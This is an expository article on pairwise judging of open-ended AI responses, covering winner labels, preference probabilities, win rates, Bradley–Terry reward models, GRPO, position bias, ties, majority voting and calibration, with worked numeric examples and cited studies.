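# Pairwise preference judging of open-ended responses: winner labels, preference probabilities and win-rate rewards

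## What a pairwise judge is and what it can report

A pairwise judge is a person or language model that reads a prompt and two written responses to it, then reports which response is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank AI systems and, increasingly, to train them. Pairwise judging matters most for open-ended prompts, for which nobody can write an answer key.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a good example, in which the task is to summarise a post from Reddit's dating-advice forum in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The poster, a twenty-year-old about to go on a first date, a bicycle trip to the beach, wants tips. The poster's own summary mentions a three-year relationship and sheer terror. A second, from a language model, leaves out the nerves and mentions that the couple met a few days ago. A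 third, from a model trained on people's preferences, includes the cycling and the nerves, and ends with a thank-you. Each summary leaves something out, and deciding which omission matters most takes judgement.

A pointwise judge would read the post with one summary at a time and score each separately. It might, for example, give three summaries 80, 80 and 85, which leaves the first two tied. A pairwise judge would read the post with two summaries together and would probably pick one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared how often ties occur under the two methods, using GPT-5 to judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses both ways. GPT-5 gave both responses in a pair the same score 59.8% of the time when it scored them separately from 0 to 100, largely because it used only about twenty different values. It declared a tie in 3.9% of pairs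 when it compared the responses directly. Some of that drop probably comes from the wording of the pairwise instructions, which allowed a tie only if the responses were truly indistinguishable.

A judge's choice of a winner also doesn't prove that the responses really differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two smaller OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses, fifty times in each format. On a ten-point scale, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners.

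*Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for visual generation, explains that a comparison can be inferred from two scores, since the higher score wins. But knowing only that the third summary beat the second is not enough to work out a score for either.

### Three signals from the same comparisons

A winner label records the result of one comparison as first, second or, if the rules allow it, tie. If the comparison is repeated, the label may change because the judge is inconsistent or because a different person is judging. The share of repetitions that a response wins estimates its preference probability, which is how likely the judge is to prefer it to the other response, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model can also output this probability directly. One of Landesberg's experiments required GPT-5 to output the probability that Response A was better as a number between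 0.0 and 1.0, with no explanation.

Averaging again, this time over opponents, gives the win rate. If $p_{ij}$ is the result of response $i$ against response $j$, and $S$ is a stated set of opponents, then

$$W_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} p_{ij}.$$

This win rate is soft if the $p_{ij}$ are preference probabilities and hard if they are winner labels, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a tie. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define a whole model's win rate from the same parts. They treat the label as a random draw and the preference probability as the chance of drawing a win. Their win rate averages that chance over prompts, the model's responses and the responses of a chosen competitor.

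Each averaging step loses information. A preference probability of 0.52 may describe one reader who can barely decide, or a hundred readers of whom 52 feel strongly one way and 48 strongly the other. In a food-testing example from Ralph Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982), two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet's pork in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. The pooled result of 8 wins in 20 makes that pork look mildly unpopular and hides the tasters' sharp disagreement. A win rate also averages over opponents, so a response can score 0.5 by being evenly matched with all of them, or by beating half of them easily and losing badly to the rest.

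People also round a preference probability to a label, counting anything above 0.5 as a win. This discards the margin, so 0.52 and 0.90 become the same verdict.

### Four responses and the Bradley–Terry model

The table below gives invented preference probabilities for four responses to one prompt, R1 to R4, as a running example. Each cell is the probability that the judge prefers the row's response to the column's.

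| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| R2 | 0.48 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| R3 | 0.48 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 |
| R4 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |

Rounding the table's probabilities to labels gives a consistent order of R1, R2, R3, R4. R1 wins every comparison narrowly, while R2 beats R3 and R4 by wide margins, so R1 has the highest hard win rate and R2 has the highest soft win rate. R1 could win 52% of the time against every other response if, for example, it were an answer in verse that slightly more than half of readers enjoy and the rest reject whatever the alternative.

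People have tried for about a century to turn comparisons into a single score for each item. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, starts from the fact that one observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone used the proportion of verdicts favoring one handwriting specimen over another to calculate the distance between them on a scale. The method worked for repeated verdicts from one observer and, with an extra assumption, for single verdicts from a group.

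Bradley and Terry proposed a closely related model in 1952. Bradley credits the mathematician Zermelo with having it first, in 1929, for chess. In the Bradley–Terry model each response $i$ has one strength $s_i$, and the preference probability depends only on the difference of strengths:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

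Here $i \succ j$ means that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$. The function $\sigma$ maps any difference in strength to a number between 0 and 1, and equal strengths give 0.5.

Under the formula, the odds of $i$ beating $j$, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are $e^{s_i-s_j}$, so odds multiply along a chain of pairs. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. For the four responses, the odds of R1 against R2 are 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083, and the odds of R2 against R3 are 0.90/0.10, or 9. Their product is 9.75, so R1 should beat R3 with probability 9.75/10.75, or about 0.91, but the table has 0.52.

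No choice of strengths can fix this. Four responses have six pair probabilities that can vary freely, but only three free strengths, since adding a constant to all four strengths leaves the probabilities they predict unchanged. If the judge compares every pair equally often, the best-fitting strengths reverse the top pair, giving R1 only about a 0.3 chance of beating R2.

How often real judgements look like this has to be measured. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, much as R1 does.

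### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Nobody knows how to write a rule that computes the reward for a good summary or a graceful movement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from human comparisons. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers left out incomparable pairs and counted a tie as half a preference for each clip. They then fitted a reward function using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a clip's total predicted reward as its strength, and trained the system to maximize that reward.

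This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): the training of a model on people's preferences, or on a model of them. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. They first sent pairs of summaries to hired labellers, who chose the better one. Next they trained a reward model, a model that learns to predict preferences and then supplies rewards. Theirs was a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. For a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost, training reduces the loss

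$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the winner's number lies well above the loser's. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with rewards in place of strengths. Only differences enter it, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

Last, they trained the summarising model to earn high rewards, using the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm. They subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing summaries unlike any that the reward model had seen. People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Both figures are win rates against reference responses, which here are the human-written summaries.

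The reward model is trained on pairs but then works as a pointwise judge, taking one response and returning one number. This is possible because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per response is enough to determine preference probabilities.

The labellers can also be models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward based on the judgements of an earlier DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to offset position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it is shown first or second. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model that gives each response a scalar, a single number. Dropping close pairs presumably makes the labels cleaner, but it also means that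 a pair like responses R1 and R2 would seldom be used to train the reward model.

Other reward models output a comparison between responses. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, often after written reasoning. It is a pairwise judge when its input is a prompt with two responses.

### GRPO and its one number per response

DeepSeek trained its model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO needs an extra network, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

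$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

that is, how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely in future and a negative one makes every token less likely, within limits that keep each update small.

If four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. Doubling all four rewards, or adding 10 to each, would leave these advantages unchanged. If the rewards are instead 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the top response is only 0.01 above the mean, yet its advantage is 1.41, nearly as large as before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes this side effect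 for prompts that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, where the small spread in rewards makes the advantages larger. With a judge of open-ended responses, GRPO can therefore amplify tiny differences in reward, including those that are only noise.

*DeepSeekMath* presents the group-relative calculation as a good match for reward models, because these usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. The match is only partial, because the formula requires one reward per response and a pairwise judge gives one verdict per pair. A group of four responses has six pairs and a group of sixteen has 120, and the verdicts alone don't determine how to convert them into four or sixteen rewards.

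Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, say this mismatch is why generative reward models, though they rank responses well, have added little benefit in reinforcement learning. They report that the usual workaround is to compare each sampled response with a single reference response, which the model in training generates by always picking its most probable next token. The reward is the probability that the sampled response is preferred to the reference. Their own proposal includes comparing the responses within the group with each other and rewarding each in proportion to the number of others it beats.

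When rewards are win rates within a group, they always add up to the same total, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, whereas scores from a pointwise judge need not. With four responses, there are six comparisons worth one point each. Each response's points are divided by its three opponents, so the win rates add up to 2. The average reward is therefore one half, whether all four responses are excellent or all four are poor.

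## The winner label

The meaning of a winner label depends on how it was produced. The judge may have been forced to choose or allowed to call a tie, and it may have read the pair in one order or both. The label may come from one verdict or from the majority of several. For example, "R1 beats R2" could come from a single reading with R1 shown first, or from twenty readings, ten in each order.

Under any of these rules the label holds little information. A verdict with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit, and one with three carries at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Most verdicts reveal less than that about which response the judge tends to prefer. If either response is equally likely to be the favourite beforehand, and the judge picks the favourite with probability $p$, one verdict supplies

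$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which one it is. That comes to 0.92 bits at a preference of 0.99, 0.53 bits at 0.90 and about 0.001 bits at 0.52. The label itself looks the same in all three cases.

### Ties

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, pick the best of several AI answers by knockout tournament. They let judges report no preference because two answers may be equally right or equally wrong, and a forced choice would then add noise.

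Judges don't always use the tie option as people do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, took 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with human verdicts on pairs of answers. People had called 24% of the pairs ties. Of five language models that read each pair once, four called ties 3% or 4% of the time. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the human rate of 24%, but apparently often called ties on the wrong pairs. When Soumik had it reason step by step first, its ties fell to 4% and its agreement with people rose from 58% to 65%.

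Analysts often drop ties after the judgments are collected. Lee (2026) drops them from human votes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* and calls the result a best case, because ties cluster in close comparisons and dropping them makes preferences look stronger. Suppose 30 of 100 readers prefer R1, 20 prefer R2 and 50 see no difference. R1's share is 60% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win for each response. R1 gets the winner label either way, although half the readers had no preference.

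### Position bias

A language model reads the two responses as one text, so one has to come first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that most of the judges it tested favoured the response that came first. It tested for this by swapping the responses and checking whether the judge still preferred the same one, which is still the usual test.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe the effect by adding one term, $b$, to the Bradley–Terry model:

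$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j + b)\ \text{ if } i \text{ comes first}, \qquad \sigma(s_i - s_j - b)\ \text{ if } i \text{ comes second}.$$

A positive $b$ favours the first response and a negative $b$ the second. In the running example, a judge with $b = 0.5$ and an underlying preference of 0.52 for R1 over R2 would pick R1 64% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. With an underlying preference of 0.90 for R2 over R3, the judge would pick R2 94% and 85% of the time. Swapping the order therefore changes the likely winner of the close pair but not of the clear one. This is consistent with evidence cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality.

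Judges vary widely in how often swapping the order of the two answers changes their verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this for 17 models available in spring 2026. The average was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed about 2% of their verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini changed 38%.

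Other tests found higher rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which is about advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges averaged 31%, and the lowest rate was 24%. These figures include changes between a win and a tie, which are milder than reversals. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates of 25%, 44% and 76% for three small models.

The direction of position bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) found Claude Haiku 4.5 sensitive to order on 908 pairs from SummEval, a collection of summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in only one. Yet Norman and colleagues found only a mild position bias in the same model on MT-Bench. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's bias on one task will hold on another.

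Written reasoning made one small model's verdicts less sensitive to the order of the responses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the responses in a sample of pairs and found that Qwen 3 4B kept its verdict 83% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited their judges' reasoning where they could, so some of those judges may be more consistent in ordinary use.

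### When the two orders disagree

The precaution that takes the least work is to judge each pair once, with the two responses in random order. Over many pairs, this stops position bias from favouring either system, but the bias can still affect any individual label.

A judge's confidence doesn't help much in spotting unreliable labels. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages for their relevance to a query, showing each pair in both orders. On about 75% of the pairs where the two orders gave contradictory preferences, the model's confidence exceeded 0.95 both times. Judging each pair in both orders is a better check, although it doubles the number of judge calls.

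If the two readings agree, the label stands. If they don't, there are several options.

Discarding the pair leaves cleaner labels, but the pairs removed will mostly be close ones. A judge tested on the rest will look more reliable than it is.

**Calling it a tie** is the rule *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) follows, and Soumik tested it. On MT-Bench, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. The other four judges gained between 0.7 and 3 points, too little to rule out chance. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, every judge did worse, and GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

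As Soumik concludes, the rule throws away correct verdicts on clear-cut pairs, but many of those verdicts were probably lucky. When a verdict depends on the order, a judge that reads only one order will be right about half the time, provided that the better response is equally likely to come first or second. Calling a tie is always wrong on LLMBar, which has no ties, but it can be right on MT-Bench, where people called a quarter of the pairs ties. The drop on LLMBar is therefore weak evidence that the judge could identify the better response in pairs where swapping the order changed its verdict.

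A better prompt reduces the need for such a rule. When Soumik added step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria to swapping, Claude Sonnet 4 called 12.5% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, down from 32.8% with swapping alone, and its agreement with people reached 69.5%.

**Toss a coin.** Guan and Du do this because a knockout match needs a winner. The coin adds noise but favours neither position.

**Averaging the two readings** of a single pair gives each response half a win if the labels are opposite, which amounts to a tie. Averaging is more useful over a whole test. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, average their judges' accuracy over both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50%.

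Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can understate the judge's preference. With a strong bias of $b = 2$, R2 would beat R3 98.5% of the time in first place and 55% in second. The average is 0.77, compared with the 0.90 that the judge would show without the bias. R2 is still the favourite, so the winner label doesn't change. Because averaging shrinks the margin, Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ separately and remove it instead.

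### Asking the same judge again

Verdicts can also change between runs when the order of the responses stays the same, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Yagubyan measured how often this happens when judges pick winners between responses with nearly equal scores.

The study's 29 tasks fell into ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics, and each came with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers each time. He prompted the judges to give exactly one label: A, B or tie. A task's flip rate is the share of its fifty verdicts that differ from the most common one.

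The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were near it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. About three in ten tasks produced no flips, and 28% had flip rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, for a reasoning task on which GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie.

Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the fifty votes and checked how often their majority matched the full result. Averaged over easy and hard tasks, a single vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90% and eleven votes 95%. The 15 tasks with flip rates of 10% or more needed fifteen votes to reach 90%. All these figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

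These numbers may not hold elsewhere, because Yagubyan chose close pairs as a stress test and both judges come from one provider. The order of the responses varied from vote to vote, so the flip rate reflects both random sampling and position bias. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from word choice, cut the mean flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service, but if the order still varied, position bias could account for some of them.

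GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 72% of the tasks. In the paper, A means both the answer in first place and the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the result may reflect position bias or the judge favouring its own answers. Yagubyan reports it as position bias but acknowledges the other explanation.

Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0 and measured the effect of repeat runs separately from the effect of swapping the order of the two responses. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.98 for agreement with itself across repeat runs, where 1 is perfect, but it changed 37% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. Repeating the comparison in only one order would not reveal this instability.

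### Decisive verdicts and nearly equal scores

Yagubyan argues that pairwise comparison can produce a winner even when the difference is weak or nonexistent, since neither model's answers scored significantly higher overall. The prompt allowed ties, so the judges didn't have to choose a winner.

A small difference in scores can be real. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better response, however small the difference, so a judge that always finds one answer slightly better should always pick it. Yagubyan's single scores, out of ten, typically varied by about 0.6 points from run to run. With fifty scores per answer, noise of that size would produce an average gap of only about 0.1 points, so the observed gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 probably include some real differences. The test of overall scores can't show whether they do, because tasks on which one model did better cancel out tasks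 on which the other did.

Landesberg provides more direct evidence from 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although the reference standard favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it agreed with the standard on 78.5% of these pairs, so comparison evidently picked up differences that the scores had missed. It was wrong or called a tie on the rest, and the label alone doesn't identify those pairs.

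### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose that a judge prefers R1 to R2 with probability $p$, that there are no ties, and that each vote is independent of the others. For an odd number of votes $n$, the chance that the majority names R1 is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The table gives this chance for three preferences.

| True preference | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
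|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 52% | 53% | 55% | 66% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the preference probability is 0.90, three votes are plenty to identify the favourite. At 0.52, eleven votes are hardly better than one, and identifying the favourite 95% of the time would take about 1,700. Yagubyan's average of eleven votes is therefore too many for most clear pairs and far too few for the closest.

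Showing that a preference exists takes even more votes. Lee gives the rule of thumb $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance of the preference from 0.5. With that many votes, a conventional significance test will detect the preference 90% of the time. Detecting a preference of 0.56 takes about 730 votes, and detecting one of 0.52 takes about 6,600. An inconclusive vote on a close pair is therefore poor evidence that the two responses are equally good.

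The table's figures also depend on the votes being independent. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each is right more often than not and they err independently. Guan and Du point out that language models share errors, so the theorem applies to them only loosely. Position bias is a simple example. If R1 is always shown second to the judge with $b = 0.5$, it wins each vote with a probability of 0.40, and wins a majority of eleven votes only about 24% of the time. Adding votes makes the wrong result more likely, but splitting them between the two orders avoids this.

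Guan and Du also vary the question, so that each vote compares the answers on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. In their tests, this method chose better answers than repeating a general comparison with the same budget.

### When a label is enough

An application that must show a user one of two responses needs only a winner label. The label also tends to be wrong when a mistake does the least harm. Picking R2 over R1 goes against a preference of 52 to 48. Picking R3 over R2 would go against a preference of 90 to 10, but a majority of three votes would make that mistake only about 3% of the time.

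Adding up winner labels can mislead because it counts every win as the same difference in quality. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, a vote favors system A's answer over system B's with probability 0.52. With one vote per prompt, A wins about 52 prompts, which reflects its small advantage. With a majority of 101 votes per prompt, A wins about 66, and with enough votes it wins nearly all of them. Taking the majority makes each label more accurate but the total more misleading, because it removes the near-even split that showed how close the systems were. A training loss or reward that uses only the labels also loses information about how close the answers were.

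## The preference probability

A preference probability of 0.70 for R1 over R2 shows how close the comparison was, which a winner label can't. It can mean that 70% of readers would prefer R1, that the judge is 70% sure R1 is better, or that the judge picks R1 in 70% of its runs. Researchers use the number in all three senses, often under the same name, and the three values can differ widely for a single pair.

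### Readers, confidence and repeat runs

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator from some population would prefer one response to the other. This probability therefore depends on the population as well as the pair of responses. Lawyers and schoolchildren could produce very different values for the same two explanations of a contract.

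Readers often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs in which four people compared each pair. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences, it found disagreement about the winner in 39% of MultiPref and in 24% of HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000 pairs. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, so most of them weren't mistakes. In one case, the prompt asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both responses were nonsense verse.

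A judge's confidence is the probability that its verdict is right by some standard, such as a correct answer or the choice of most readers. The repeat rate is how often the same judge with the same settings returns the same verdict, so measuring it requires no such standard.

Suppose readers split 50/50 over the two bean poems, and a judge has seen enough similar cases to predict this. The share of readers who prefer each poem is 0.50, while the judge's confidence that readers are evenly split might be 0.95. If the prompt requires the judge to name a winner, it might pick the poem with the neater rhymes in 40 of 50 runs, a repeat rate of 0.80. Anyone who mistook the 0.95 for a share of readers would think that almost everyone preferred one poem.

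A probability of 0.50 can also come from the judge's ignorance. Suppose one of two proofs has a subtle error that the judge can't find. Every mathematician who checked them carefully would choose the same proof, but the judge's honest confidence in either is 0.50. A stronger judge could settle this comparison, unlike the one between the poems, which no judge could settle.

Reporting a range helps to tell these situations apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives each reward a lower bound $\underline{r}$ and an upper bound $\overline{r}$. The uncertainty comes from having limited training data. For responses 1 and 2, the preference probability then lies between

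$$\sigma(\underline{r}_1-\overline{r}_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(\overline{r}_1-\underline{r}_2).$$

If both rewards are 0 ± 0.1, the preference probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. If both are 0 ± 1.5, it ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. The best estimate is 0.50 in both cases, but only the narrow range is evidence of an even split.

Without such a range, a judge's output is weak evidence of whether readers are divided. The language-model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. They also checked whether conventional reward models give smaller margins to divided pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a preference probability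 near 0.5 from one of them is no evidence that readers disagree.

### Ways of obtaining the number

#### Token probabilities

When a judge is about to write its verdict, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits for the labels A and B, the softmax function turns them into a probability:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A-z_B).$$

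To offset position bias, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, calculate the probability of preferring the same response in both orders and take the average:

$$\bar p = \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{forward}}+p_{\text{reverse}}).$$

Where the prompt allows a tie, half of the tie's probability can go to each response.

The probabilities from the two orders should be averaged before a verdict is chosen. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two procedures with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and ties allowed. Taking the most likely verdict from each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better response, and 57.5% on MT-Bench. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict raised accuracy to 73.1% and 78.1%. The procedures differ only when the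 two orders give different verdicts, so the sizes of the two probabilities evidently still hold useful information about those pairs, which many developers discard or call ties.

Token probabilities cost almost nothing to read, but some commercial services don't reveal them.

#### Repeated votes

If a judge picks R1 in $k$ of $n$ runs, the estimated preference probability is $\hat p = k/n$. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate. For ten runs and a true rate of 0.70, this is about 0.14. Ten runs are therefore enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5 from 0.9, but not from 0.6.

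The share also depends on the temperature. For a judge that writes only a label, the share of votes for A approaches $\sigma((z_A-z_B)/T)$ at temperature $T$. A token probability of 0.70 for A would give A a vote share of 0.70 at a temperature of 1, about 0.84 at 0.5, and 1 at 0.

Some researchers collect votes from several models instead of one, but the share of models that agree is not the chance that the majority is right. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested this with 17 models judging conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots. The models' majority differed from the human preference 34% of the time, and 25% of the time even in the half of the pairs with the most one-sided votes. Selecting the half by the models' probabilities instead of their votes lowered the error only slightly, to 23%. Models can agree for the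 wrong reason because they share training data and stylistic habits.

#### Stated probabilities

The judge can also state the preference probability directly. This takes one call, works with any model, and can follow written reasoning. However, "How likely is A to be better?" and "How confident are you in your verdict?" ask for different numbers. If a judge picks R2 with a confidence of 0.80, a developer would usually record a preference probability of 0.20 for R1. That conversion is wrong if the judge means it is 80% sure of its overall assessment, as with the poems. Asking what share of readers would prefer A avoids the ambiguity.

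#### Reward differences

A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability as $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. For example, rewards of 1.20 and 0.35 give 0.70. The model scores each response separately, so the order can't affect the result. The formula applies only if the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a model predicts helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, a difference of 1 needn't mean a probability of 0.73. The method also has the Bradley–Terry model's restrictions, so it can't reproduce the preferences in the running example.

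### What written reasoning does to token probabilities

Wang and colleagues ran their judges with and without a brief written explanation before the verdict. They measured the spread of probability over the possible verdicts by its standard deviation, which for two options is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for certainty. The table shows the average spread when the judges picked a winner.

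| Judge | Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 0.215 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 0.186 | 0.331 |

For a single pair, a spread of 0.331 would mean a probability of about 0.87 for the favoured response, and a spread of 0.186 would mean about 0.96. GPT-4o was close to certain even without reasoning, with a spread of 0.114 that corresponds to a probability of 0.987. Reasoning raised that probability to 0.9999.

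The reason is that a token probability depends on everything the model has already written. Suppose that a judge would argue for R1 in 60% of runs and for R2 in 40%. Once it has written an argument ending in "so R1 is more helpful", it will almost certainly write R1 as its verdict, with a probability of 0.99, say. After the opposite argument, the probability of R1 would be 0.01. Over all the arguments $t$ that the judge might write,

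$$P(\text{R1}) = \sum_t P(t)\,P(\text{R1}\mid t) = 0.6\times 0.99+0.4\times 0.01 \approx 0.60.$$

When a judge writes an argument before its verdict, a single run gives a preference probability of 0.99 or 0.01, never 0.60, even if the judge would favor the first response in 60% of runs. Most of the uncertainty is about which argument the judge will write, and that is settled by the time it gives the verdict. Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening. Averaging several runs would recover the 0.60 but take several times the compute. The average would still measure how often the judge picks a response, which may differ from the share of readers who prefer it.

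Reasoning can make a judge's verdicts more accurate while making its probabilities less accurate. Averaged over both response orders, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench with reasoning and 68.6% without. GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) and slightly worse on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%). GPT-4o's probabilities always had the lowest squared error without reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and asked for brief explanations, so the effect on accuracy may differ for models that reason at length.

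Stated probabilities can avoid this problem, since a judge that has weighed both sides can still write "0.6". In tests by Li and colleagues, reasoning first reduced the mean squared error between stated probabilities and target shares from 0.126 to 0.107 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.182 to 0.157 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

### How an accurate judge can be badly calibrated

A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens: of all the verdicts that it gives with a confidence of 0.80, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence. For each bin $m$, they compare the average confidence $c_m$ with the share of right verdicts $a_m$, and then weight the gaps by the number of verdicts $n_m$ in the bin:

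$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m-c_m|.$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time and always claims 99% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09. If the better response is equally likely to be A or B, a judge that always gives A a probability of 0.50 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which response is better.

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls. Suppose a judge has the right preferences but triples their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A preference of 0.52 becomes 0.56, 0.60 becomes 0.77, and 0.90 becomes 0.999. The winner labels and the order of the pairs from least to most certain stay the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing change to a judge's scores preserves their ranking, so good ranking doesn't show that the probabilities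 are right.

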